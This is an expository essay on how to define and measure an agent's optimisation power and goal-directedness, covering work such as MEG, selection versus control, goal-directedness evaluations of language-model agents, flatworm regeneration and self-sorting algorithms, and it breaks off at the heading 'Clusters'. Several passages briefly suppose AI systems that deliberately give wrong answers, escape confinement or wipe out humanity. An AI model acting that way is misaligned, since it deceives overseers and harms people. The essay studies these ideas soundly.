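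A person who sets 30 coins to the same string every time would score 30 bits for the goal of producing that string, the maximum for 30 two-way choices. MEG, unlike Ruth's message, doesn't include the bits needed to name the goal. So if we allow any goal about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. This is the old problem that any policy maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by measuring goals over variables that exclude the system's actions, and they mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative.

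"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right. The squares between them are a cliff, and at each move there is a 30% chance that wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended. As the agent's behaviour became more random, its MEG score fell towards zero, both when measured against the actual reward and when a small neural network searched for the goal that fitted best.

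In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The best policies had lower MEG scores for the actual reward, because it was easier to succeed by accident. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if only those were its goal. MEG therefore gave strong evidence of a goal, but a narrower one than the policy was actually optimised for.

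A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues helps when an observer can't guess an agent's target. Suppose an agent's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. Then the agent looks at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's, so we can find evidence of goals without knowing the later target. We still have to choose which variables to watch, and the goal-directedness score may be misleadingly low if the agent cares about one we didn't think to measure. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, and don't conclude from it that the agent has none.

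### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement of agency depends on choices of this sort, which they together call a reference frame. On the account they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs.

Each condition requires the observer to choose something. If a person is holding a stick, we could draw the person's boundary at the hand or at the tip of the stick. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall doesn't seem to be the source of the action, but in a formal model the source depends on which causal variables we include. A rule that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if only a change of rule does. As for goals, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees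 might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and report no calculations or tests. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) takes a mathematical approach and raises a similar doubt. It holds that a system can generally be an agent in many different ways, depending on how we interpret it, and questions whether we can tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

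Some frames are still more useful than others. Abel and colleagues cite a classic result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Such a reward predicts nothing, so it would never shorten Ruth's message. Evidence can also lead observers with different frames to agree. If describing a coin-controlling mind takes 50 bits in one observer's frame and 500 in another's, the first will believe in it after 3 identical runs and the second after 18. But more runs won't settle whether the stick is part of the person.

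### Human goals in the prior

When Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed preferences in 2008, another commenter pointed out that we already have elaborate ideas, based on our own preferences, of what intelligent beings should want. Anyone who speculates about aliens or machines, the commenter wrote, has to justify limiting the preferences they might have. The objection that the definition describes creatures like ourselves can apply here too, because the formula allows any ordering, but an observer who has to infer the ordering may look only for human ones. In the grid, for example, the four possible goals were the four brightly coloured things a person would notice first.

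Predictions don't raise this problem, because we can check them all against the same reality. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that two minds extremely good at steering will often head for different destinations.

The harm done by human-like assumptions depends on whether the observer treats strange goals as unlikely or as impossible. Suppose an observer of the coin spreads half the probability evenly over 100 strings that people might want, such as all heads or the digits of pi, and the other half evenly over all 2<sup>30</sup> strings. A familiar string then takes at most 7.6 bits to specify, and a strange one takes 31. If the mind itself takes another 50 bits to describe, the observer will recognise a mind with a familiar target after two runs and one with a strange target after three. An observer who gives strange strings no probability at all will never recognise the mind with the strange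 target, however many runs there are.

Assumptions about mistakes can also be based too closely on humans. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, and will make surprising errors that few people would make. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent is equally likely to make a mistake at every step. A system that navigated corridors extremely well but was very bad at corners would therefore look less like an agent than it should.

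### Judging by the means

Another proposal is to measure an agent's intelligence by the extent to which it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are useful steps towards many different ends. This avoids having to guess the agent's final goal. *Instrumental convergence* gives a way to identify these instrumental goals. If a simple class of strategies contains the best policies for most goals with short descriptions, that class is a convergent instrumental strategy.

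The proposal avoids judging intelligence by a fixed goal, because a machine that maximises paperclips isn't stupid just because it makes few staples. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both harness a great deal of energy, perhaps from the stars, and we could score them on that instead. We would also judge them across a range of environments, so that an agent with good strategies didn't score badly because of bad luck.

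This should work for some targets that look like noise. If a mind wanted to arrange all the atoms of a planet in one random-looking pattern, we might mistake the result for rubble, but we would have little trouble recognising the power stations it built along the way.

In support, the proposal quotes the philosopher Nick Land, who says intelligence produces "local extropy", a fall in entropy in one place, and can be recognised by its "avoidance of probable outcomes". *Book review: Xenosystems* (2024), which discusses a collection of Land's blog posts, notes the similarity to Yudkowsky's bits. But Land's definition doesn't mention preferences, so it is closer to the narrowing reading.

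Defining intelligence by its effect on the future makes it hard to tell some minds from a fair coin. Every string of 30 flips is equally improbable, so in a single run the coin's string is as improbable as any a mind could produce. Over many runs, a mind that always produces the same string can be distinguished from the coin, because its output has an entropy of 0 and the coin's has an entropy of 30 bits. But if the mind keeps changing its string, its output looks like the coin's again.

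Land's definition may also count too many things as intelligent. A freezer reduces local entropy when it turns water into ice. Land adds that an intelligent system corrects its behaviour according to its results, but a freezer with a thermostat does that too. According to the review, such feedback is necessary but not sufficient for high intelligence.

Reaching a sufficiently specific outcome doesn't always involve pursuing convergent instrumental goals, though the proposal assumes it does when it treats Land's idea as much the same as its own. One particular sequence of heads and tails in a row of 30 coins is a very specific outcome, but anyone can produce it by turning over about 15 coins by hand. Doing the same with a million coins would take a long time, but it wouldn't require a new source of energy.

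A commenter objected that these goals make sense only in games of many turns. An agent gathers energy now to use later, and a single-turn game has no later turns, yet an agent can still play it well or badly. The proposal's author replied that games of many turns matter more, since an AI that did something as big as inventing new technology would presumably need many turns. For single questions, one could measure accuracy instead. But a system that knew the answers and deliberately gave wrong ones would then be rated as unintelligent, which is the kind of mistake the proposal was meant to avoid.

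Some agents do badly on this measure because of what they want. A very impatient agent won't spend time gathering energy, and an agent that wants only to stop existing has little use for it. The author accepts that these agents would count as relatively unintelligent. But an impatient agent might be extremely clever at getting quick results, which a measure based on long preparation would miss.

### Agents that nobody could interpret

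The same proposal describes an observer who doesn't know enough physics to recognise an agent's goal. Someone who knew only Newton's laws and watched an agent build quantum computers might conclude that it strongly preferred very specific arrangements of matter, but have no idea why.

The philosopher David Roden, in *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), uses "posthuman" for an agent that technology has made independent of human social systems. A posthuman could act outside what he calls the "wide human", the system of people together with their institutions, cultures and techniques. A robot that depends on its human-related functions to exist is still part of that system. In *Dark posthumanism* (2016), Roden grants that independence from us doesn't make something unintelligible, but he sees reasons to allow that posthumans "could be effectively uninterpretable".

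On a strict version of the intentional stance, an optimiser whose target looks like noise is close to a contradiction, because a system that nobody could usefully interpret wouldn't be an agent. Roden doesn't accept that human practice sets the limits of agency. He rejects accounts of the subject that rest on human experience or social practice, so he thinks the question "What is an agent?" has no purely conceptual answer.

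The word "effectively" also allows for agents that are interpretable in principle. Suppose a mind wants each run of 30 coin flips to match the next 30 binary digits that a good cipher generates from a secret 128-bit key. Suppose also that it takes 600 bits to describe the cipher and key, and another 50 to describe the mind. After 100 runs, an observer who knew the key could shorten the list of 3,000 flips by 2,350 bits, which is overwhelming evidence for the mind. Anyone else would have to search through about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> keys, and until they found the right one, the coin would pass every practical test of fairness.

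## A problem solver that does not change the world

The mind with the secret key controlled a coin, so it scored 30 bits a run even though nobody could tell. Other capable systems control nothing outside themselves. A commenter on *Optimization*, whom others called Will, imagined two identical computers running the same powerful software, locked under the Moon's surface. Only one has enough chemical energy and heat around it to work its way up to nuclear fusion or get out in some other way.

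Suppose each computer's goal is to make a particular pattern on the surface, one that chance would produce once in 2<sup>40</sup> tries. Both have enough power to think, and they come up with the same plan. The first gets out, makes the pattern and scores 40 bits, while the second stays where it is and scores 0. Will asked whether the energy counted as part of the optimisation process, and how much of the universe one would have to include before the process had a definite optimisation power.

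A participant in *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion, gave one possible answer, which is that the score belongs to a whole system: an agent with its code, its hardware and the power available to it. The definition fails only if we want the optimisation power of an algorithm on its own. On this view, the two computers are parts of different systems, so 40 and 0 are the correct scores.

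The scores are also useful for Yudkowsky's purpose. He wanted a concept for discussing AI that could help or harm humanity on a global scale, and he pointed out that an AI that wipes us out does so whether or not we consider it "really intelligent". The scores are the right guide for predicting what will happen to the Moon's surface, but someone deciding whether to run a power cable down to the second computer needs to know what it would do with the power, and can't learn that from a score of 0.

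### Dividing by resources

Another commenter, Nominull, similarly objected that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, a man who loses his limbs immediately becomes much less intelligent. Tim Tyler added that optimisation power ought to have something to do with solving optimisation problems, and that the solutions' effect on the world "seems like a side issue".

Yudkowsky answered Nominull by separating power from intelligence. He defined power as the ability to shape the world and intelligence as the efficient use of time, computing, senses and muscles to do so, which is the "efficient" in "efficient cross-domain optimization". On this view, the man has lost power, but if he can still get the world to do what he wants, he must be very intelligent.

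Dividing by resources helps the amputee, because he can still do something. If he used to achieve 30 bits a day with three units of muscle and now achieves 10 bits with one, his ratio of bits to muscle hasn't changed. But if we also count his brain and his working hours, which haven't shrunk, his ratio falls. So whether he is rated less intelligent depends on how much muscle we treat as equal to an hour of thought.

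Dividing by resources still gives the sealed computer a score of 0, since 0 divided by any amount is 0. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described the same problem with a vastly intelligent AI that has sensors and a power source but no internet connection, human contact or robot arm. It can only think about what it would do if it could act, so the definition would lead us to disregard it. Another commenter gave the reverse case, a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and now has far more optimisation power than Einstein. Dividing by resources handles this case well enough, provided that we count the money as a resource.

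Tyler's remark suggests scoring the solution instead of its effects. A computer that solves a problem changes its own memory. If there are 2<sup>40</sup> possible plans for reaching the surface and only one works, we could treat the plan in memory as the outcome, and both computers would score 40 bits. "It will end up with a plan that works" is also a useful prediction about either machine, so this ordering passes Yudkowsky's test. But we would have to examine the machine's memory and know how it encodes plans. With enough freedom to choose the code, we could interpret any memory, even one full of random digits, as containing a working plan.

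### If somebody connected it

We could instead leave the machine closed and ask what it would achieve if somebody connected it to the world. The baseline is already hypothetical, since it describes what would have happened without the system or, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows, after some default action. This repair makes the result hypothetical as well. If *o*<sub>c</sub> is the outcome the machine would reach through connection *c*, and P<sub>c</sub> gives the probabilities of outcomes if random signals came down the same connection, then

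$$\mathrm{OP}_c = \log_2\frac{1}{P_c(\{x \in \Omega : x \succeq o_c\})}$$

The random signals matter because without them we could connect the machine to engineers who were going to make the pattern anyway, and give the machine credit for their work.

On this measure the two Moon computers tie whatever the connection, which is surely right. The measure is less reliable for machines that are less alike, because each could come first with one connection and last with another. A link to a chess server makes a chess program look strong, a telephone line favours a machine that is good at persuading people, and a mechanical digger favours one that knows about soil.

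Averaging over the ways a machine could be connected to an environment requires weighting them. Legg and Hutter's formula gives the simplest environments the most weight, but a sealed machine might have been designed for a complicated one. A participant in the 2012 discussion preferred to put several optimisers in a room and see which was left at the end. This would give them all the same connection, but it would probably favour a bulldozer over a theorem prover.

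The amputee has a natural choice of connection, because we know what human arms can do and he spent years learning to use his. A new machine has no such history. We could choose whichever connection makes it score highest, but nobody can try them all, so the highest score found is only a lower limit on what the machine could do.

### The size of a target and the difficulty of hitting it

Even with a fair connection, the number of bits might be a poor guide to ability. Legg objected that the size of a target doesn't show how hard it is to hit. His objection applied to the robots' hard maze, but a combination lock is a more precise example.

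Suppose a lock opens to one string of 20 binary digits, out of 1,048,576. On the first lock, a light shows whether the digit you have just changed is now right. You can set the digits one at a time and open it in about 20 tries. The second lock gives no sign until the whole string is correct. If you try the strings one after another without repeating any, you will need on average

$$\frac{2^{20}+1}{2} \approx 524{,}000 \text{ tries}$$

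Opening either lock scores 20 bits. Longer strings widen the gap:

| Digits | Tries with feedback on each digit | Average tries without feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 20 | about 524,000 | 20 bits |
| 60 | about 60 | about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 60 bits |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 5 × 10<sup>300</sup> | 1,000 bits |

At a billion tries a second, opening the 60-digit lock without feedback takes about 18 years, while opening the 1,000-digit lock with feedback takes a millionth of a second and scores far more. Phil Goetz, another commenter, gave a version without locks, where a program must find the point nearest the centre of a space. Adding dimensions can raise the score as high as we like without making the task harder. Yudkowsky had offered his bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", and Legg complained that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware would get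 massive scores.

A commenter named Andy thought there must be some transformation that turns the hard space into an easy one, which would let us compare the two kinds of problem by the sizes of their targets. Legg agreed that such transformations exist. For instance, we could list all the points in order of desirability, and the best one would be at the top. But whoever made the list has already solved the problem, so finding the top of it no longer tests the optimiser.

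Another participant noted that transforming the space amounts to putting different probabilities on it, and that we could measure how much information the change adds. This helps explain what the score counts. Picking out one string from 2<sup>20</sup> takes 20 bits of information, however we obtain them. The first lock gives us 1 bit per try. On the second, a failed first try gives us only about 0.0000014 bits, because it rules out one string in about a million.

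Yudkowsky replied that what counts as difficult depends on who is searching. A good enough programmer might find a chess program like Deep Blue as easy to write as a list of Fibonacci numbers, but the program would still beat just as many opponents. He would compare Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, the champion it played, because both have to find good moves in every game. He would compare Deep Blue's programmers with natural selection, because they did their work once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. He also accepted that we could give more probability to the places a searcher would look first. If your keys are in your coat half the time, finding them there would then score only 1 bit. But he warned that choosing those probabilities brings our own intelligence into the problem.

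This answer works well for chess but less well for the second lock. If every string is equally likely and the lock gives no feedback until it opens, no strategy averages fewer than 524,000 tries, so the difficulty comes from the lock and not from any lack of intelligence in the person opening it.

Dividing by the number of tries doesn't isolate ability either. It gives 1 bit per try for the first lock and about 0.00004 for the second. A person who opened both as well as anyone could would seem 26,000 times as intelligent on the first lock as on the second. We can compare two people fairly by giving them the same lock. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* recommended roughly this, measuring the time, cost or number of tries an agent needs to solve problems drawn at random from a specified class. This works, but somebody has to choose the class, much as somebody had to choose the connection.

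### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that Yudkowsky's "optimisation" covers two things that people should keep apart, selection and control.

A selection process can generate any candidate, measure how good it is, and try again. Trying one candidate doesn't affect how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. One example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and gradually becomes less likely to accept changes that make it worse. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world. Each turn affects which turns are available next, and the missile can't go back to try another route.

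Optimisation power works well as a measure of selection, because the candidates and the scoring rule are given in advance and we can compare the result with a random candidate. With a controller, such as a missile's guidance system, we have to work out where else the missile could have gone and what an unguided missile would have done. We may also have to infer the target, which may not be written down anywhere inside the controller.

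Selection and control often occur together, one inside the other. A chess program is a controller, since every move it makes in a real game counts, but it picks each move by selection among the many it considers. Demski would therefore measure it both as a controller, by how well it does in the world, and as a selector, by how good an option it finds within its own model of the world.

The sealed computers score 40 bits and 0 as controllers, but both score 40 as selectors because they found the same plan among the same 2<sup>40</sup>. We can score them as selectors without imagining a cable. This also fits Tyler's view that solving the problem is different from affecting the world.

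But a selector's score is only as reliable as its model. Suppose a third computer under the Moon has a model that wrongly places it under Mars. If it searches 2<sup>40</sup> plans and finds the best one for Mars, it also scores 40 bits, even though the plan would fail as soon as the machine started digging.

Demski treats the distinction between selection and control as provisional. If checking a candidate takes more and more resources, a selection process eventually has to commit to one without checking any, and then it is a controller. A clever search also has to choose what to examine next, and because each check takes time, that choice is itself a form of control. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, but says he is still somewhat confused about them.

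### Systems that predict

To penalise the computer for believing it is under Mars, we need a way to score its beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, and *If Anyone Builds It* gives a way to score prediction.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue. If we paid her in proportion to the probability she gave to the right answer, she would do best by exaggerating. Claiming 100% would earn 0.8 on average, while an honest 80% would earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If we instead score the logarithm of that probability, honesty pays:

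$$0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx -0.72$$

If she claimed 90%, her score would average about −0.79, and if she claimed 100%, her score would be minus infinity whenever the sky was grey. Other rules also reward honesty, but the logarithm also gives two questions the same total score whether we ask them separately or as one.

The sealed computers can earn this score without affecting anything outside them. Suppose they have an instrument that measures gravity. If the first two assigned a probability of 1/2 to the reading that it then gave, and the third assigned 1/1,000, the third's score is about 9 bits worse.

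A definition based on both prediction and steering can therefore include a system that does not change the world, which a definition based on steering alone would leave out. But *If Anyone Builds It* explains that the two are hard to separate in practice. Good predictions often require experiments, and someone who finds halfway through building the apparatus that it needs stronger magnets has to change course. Choosing what to think about next is also a form of steering, so a system that predicts well has to steer at least its own thoughts. This is close to Demski's observation about clever searches.

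Theorem provers remain a difficult case. Suppose a prover answers yes or no to a mathematical question, and beforehand we think both answers are equally likely. A correct answer has a baseline probability of one half, so it scores 1 bit of optimisation power. If the prover is certain and correct, its forecast also scores 1 bit better than a 50% forecast. It gets the same score for settling a conjecture that has been open for a century as for saying whether 91 is prime. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed the same limit for an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads. It can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then surrounds a star with machinery to make sure that it succeeded.

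Asking the prover for a full proof raises its score, because very few strings of symbols are valid proofs. But valid proofs become rarer with each extra line, so a long routine proof can score higher than a short ingenious one. Adding prediction to the definition therefore makes it cover the prover but does not weaken Legg's objection.

### Language models as agents

Language models also began as predictors. Developers train them to predict the next fragment of a text and score them on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct fragment. Some people who write about AI alignment therefore expected that foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses, would not fit the pattern of an agent cleanly. They thought a system could be able to think largely without wanting anything, and worried that a theory of agents might apply poorly to the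 systems that matter most.

Since then, it has become common to run these models as agents. A program gives the model a task, carries out the actions it picks with tools such as a web browser, and reports back the results. A network that changes nothing as a file on a disk can change a great deal when it runs as an agent, so it resembles each of the Moon computers at different times. The agent's optimisation power depends on the prompt and the tools as well as the network.

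Tools give a model the means to pursue a goal, but it may not make full use of them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model applies to a goal set in the prompt. If R is how well it does, their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use of ability}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

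In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them any number of times, with some error each time. A random tower averages 15 centimetres. Suppose a model could average 17 by measuring as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task. If it actually averages 16.5, it gains 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over a random tower, so it scores 0.75.

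Most of the eight models fell short of 1, the score for full goal-directedness, on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. On a task that involved planning and building, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but still scored close to 1, because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

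This formula rates the amputee more favourably than optimisation power does, because someone who does his best with his remaining abilities scores 1. For the sealed computer, it gives 0/0. Nothing the computer does affects the surface, so its best effort has the same result there as a random one.

A model can also fail because it is wrong about where things are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through grids towards a goal square. To distinguish errors about location from a failure to pursue the goal, they also trained a separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity.

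The maps were blurry but usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many of the errors came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal, so some wrong moves would be right even on a random map. Arghal and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity in a single layer, at the places where their probes had read the map, but this did not affect the model's choices. They therefore leave open whether the model uses the map they found.

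When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, their model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it nearer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. Those moves are wasted if judged only by the goal in the prompt, but it might be better to say that this goal competes with habits the model learned as a predictor.

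*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates a model's errors into bias, the errors it repeats, and variance, the errors that change from one attempt to the next. In an experiment where models learned to imitate a known optimising procedure, bias fell sharply as the models got larger, but variance fell more slowly, especially over long sequences.

These results support the old expectation that such models would not fit the agent pattern cleanly, but not the stronger idea that the pattern doesn't apply. A model that fetches a key, opens a door and reaches its goal every time is steering, at least on that grid. Neither experiment shows how consistently the much stronger models of late 2026 pursue the goals people give them. Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025 and left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies.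 Arghal and colleagues studied one small model on grids it could see in full.

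## Flatworms, sorting programs and bottle caps

A model that crosses a grid to its goal square may be steering towards the square or repeating a learned route. One way to find out is to move the model back three squares along the way. If it still reaches the goal, it can't have been following a fixed list of moves.

Alex Flint, who writes about AI alignment, based a definition on this kind of test in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an "optimizing system" as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, called its basin of attraction, and still gets there if disturbed on the way. An observer can identify such a system without knowing what it prefers or how improbable the result was.

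### A ball in a valley

Flint's plainest example is a ball rolling in a valley. The basin is every place in the valley where the ball might start, and the target set is the bottom. The ball still ends up at the bottom if you knock it sideways, but if you put it over the ridge at the basin's edge, it rolls somewhere else. Mathematicians call this kind of target set an attractor, and Flint says his concept is very close to theirs.

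A system can come to rest without meeting Flint's definition. Billiard balls always stop eventually, but if you move one while the others are rolling, they stop in a different arrangement. A satellite nudged out of its orbit stays in the new one. The side-blotched lizards in the zero-sum game are like the satellite, because releasing extra orange males would permanently move the population to another loop. The definition would include a lizard population only if it spirals in to equal shares.

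A computer program can have a basin too. Flint prints one that finds √2 by starting from a guess *x* and repeatedly moving it downhill on the curve (x² − 2)²:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2-2)$$

After a guess of 1, the next guess is 1.004. Near the answer, each step removes about 1.6% of the error, so the error halves every 43 steps. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it heads back towards √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if you did this to them. The program Flint prints doesn't reach √2 from every first guess, though he writes that the first guess can be any number. From −1 it settles on −√2, and from 0 it stops at once because the curve is flat there. From 30 it overshoots by more each time, and the guesses grow without limit.

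Suppose a robot's goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. On a smooth slope, the ball would get there anyway, so the robot's optimisation power is 0 bits, much like that of the caretaker whose building would have stayed safe anyway. Flint would put a barrier across the slope. The ball alone would stop there, but a good enough robot would lift it over. Similarly, we could break one of the caretaker's windows and check whether it was repaired by the end of the week. Flint's test can therefore detect an ability that the score in bits misses when nothing goes wrong.

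Flint measures a system's robustness by how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb and how large they can be. Adding the robot reduces robustness in one respect, since changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it. A critical review that appears with *The ground of optimization* objects that the phrase about disturbances is redundant, because a system pushed to another point in its basin will, by the definition of a basin, carry on from there. On this view, robustness is just the width of the basin, if we count barriers and memory cells among the things that can vary.

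The definition doesn't separate the optimiser from the thing it optimises. The two are easy to tell apart when a robot moves a vase, but not in a tree. A tree grows new branches when you cut some off, and it may sprout a new trunk if you cut it at the base. Natural selection produced the tree but doesn't direct this particular tree's growth, and the tree's DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell. Flint would therefore ask only whether the whole system is an optimising one, not which part is the optimiser.

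### Worms that regrow from a sliver

Planarians are small flatworms with an unusually wide basin. Lobo, Beane and Levin (2012), in *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*, report that 1/279th of a worm, or a piece with as few as 10,000 cells, can grow into a whole worm within one to two weeks, and that the head and tail always form in their original orientation. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* adds that some species reproduce by splitting and regrowing, so mutations accumulate in their cells, but the worms still rebuild the right anatomy nearly every time.

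*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment from Levin's laboratory. The researchers cut the heads and tails off worms and briefly disrupted electrical communication in the remaining trunks with a drug that blocks gap junctions, channels through which neighbouring cells exchange signals directly. According to The Scientist, a quarter of the worms grew two heads.

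The rest looked normal and matched untreated worms in their tissues, in the activity of important genes for head and tail, and in the distribution of their stem cells. But Durant and colleagues concluded that these worms had stored the altered body plan too. If a quarter of such worms grow two heads after each round of cutting, the chance that one still has a single head after five rounds is (3/4)<sup>5</sup>, or about 24%.

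The two-headed shape also lasts. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes earlier work by Oviedo and colleagues, who cut two-headed worms again in plain water. The worms kept growing two heads long after the drug had left their bodies.

Flint's term "retargetability" means how easily a tiny change can give a system a new target set without making it less robust. A robot has a lot of retargetability because its goal may depend on a few memory cells, while a ball in a valley has almost none. The flatworm has more than one might expect, given that its genes stay the same. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports a related result in another species, *Girardia dorotocephala*. After researchers cut off the worms' heads and briefly applied a gap-junction blocker, some worms grew heads shaped like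 those of three other species, and their brains changed shape too.

The evidence for lasting change comes largely from Levin and his collaborators, but the idea that electricity helps set the body axis is older. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* recounts that in the 1940s and 1950s Marsh and Beams used electrical signals to control which end of a fragment became the head.

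How the worm stores its shape is less clear. Levin regards the target shape as a setpoint, like the temperature on a thermostat, that experience can rewrite. He compares this to an effect deer farmers know, in which an injury to an antler makes an extra branch grow at the same place on next year's antlers. In another laboratory, Stückemann, Cleland and colleagues (2017) found a mechanism that doesn't seem to need a stored picture of a worm. A signal called Wnt forms a gradient from tail to head, feedback maintains the gradient, and the head and tail ends suppress each other.

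Feedback alone could explain why two heads persist. If a ball rests in one of two hollows, a single push over the ridge between them moves it permanently to the other, even though nothing in the landscape represents where the ball should be. Explaining the worms that only look normal requires a third hollow, for worms that look normal until someone cuts them and can then regenerate with either one head or two. So the lasting change is good evidence that the worm has several attractors, but weaker evidence that it represents a goal.

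The worm doesn't correct every error either. It can regrow a lost head and still keep an eye in the wrong place. *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance* found that the body's positional signals determine where a new eye grows, but an old eye that no longer lines up with them can survive. The old eye competes with properly placed organs for the migrating cells that renew both.

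### Competence in any problem space

Levin generalises from such cases. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) follow the psychologist William James in treating intelligence as a degree of "competency in navigating a problem space" to reach goals despite obstacles. A goal is a state that a system has some ability to reach under a range of difficulties. The space can be an ordinary room or the set of possible anatomies, which Levin calls morphospace. Tadpoles with scrambled faces, for instance, grow into frogs with their features in the right places.

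People are good at noticing intelligence in medium-sized things that move at medium speeds, and Levin thinks this makes them miss it elsewhere. Optimisation power doesn't rule out such cases, but to recognise them an observer has to think of ranking anatomies.

Worms are complicated enough to hide any number of mechanisms, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the same competence in a system with nothing hidden. They took three textbook methods of sorting a list and removed the central program. Each of 100 numbers instead followed its own rule:

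- In the bubble version, a number swaps places with its left neighbour if it is the smaller of the two, or with its right neighbour if it is the larger.
- In the insertion version, a number moves left past a larger neighbour once everything to its left is in order.
- In the selection version, a number has a target position, at first the far left, and swaps with whatever is there if that is larger.

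The lists sorted themselves using a rule that fits in a sentence. A list of 100 different numbers has about 9 × 10<sup>157</sup> possible orders, so one that always reaches the right order scores about 525 bits of optimisation power against a random baseline, which is a lot for such a short rule.

### Frozen numbers and apparent detours

Zhang and colleagues then froze one, two or three numbers, to imitate damaged cells. A frozen number never started a move, and in some runs the others couldn't move it either. At the end, they counted the numbers that were smaller than their left neighbour. These are the averages over 100 runs:

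| Version | Frozen numbers | One frozen | Two frozen | Three frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Others can move them | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Bubble | Nothing can move them | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection | Others can move them | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Selection | Nothing can move them | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

The self-sorting versions all made fewer errors than the centrally controlled ones. This is good evidence of robustness, and the kind of evidence needed to apply Flint's definition.

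Zhang and colleagues also claim that the lists show "delayed gratification", which means temporarily moving away from a goal to get round an obstacle. James had contrasted this with magnets, which just press against a piece of wood placed between them. Zhang and colleagues tracked sortedness, the percentage of numbers in order with respect to their left neighbour, and found that it sometimes fell before it rose. Their score for such detours in the bubble version averaged 0.24 with no frozen numbers and 0.37 with three.

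But whether the list goes backwards depends on how we measure its progress. Take the list 2, 4, 1, 3. The only neighbours in the wrong order are 4 and 1, and swapping them gives 2, 1, 4, 3. Sortedness falls from 75% to 50% (the first number always counts as in order). Two more swaps raise it to 75% and then 100%. If we instead count all the pairs in the wrong order, neighbours or not, the total falls with each swap, from 3 to 2, then 1, then 0.

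Swapping two neighbours changes the order of only that pair. In the bubble and insertion versions, every swap therefore removes exactly one wrongly ordered pair, even when some numbers are frozen, so the number of such pairs never rises. Frozen numbers do seem to change the sequence of swaps enough to make sortedness dip more, but comparing this with a detour around a barrier is misleading.

The same count explains how much work the lists do. Half of all the pairs in a shuffled list are in the wrong order on average, so a list of *n* numbers needs

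$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{4}$$

swaps, which is 2,475 when *n* is 100. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 2,449 for bubble, 2,483 for insertion and 2,476 for a mixture of the two. The differences are no larger than one would expect by chance in 100 runs.

### Clusters

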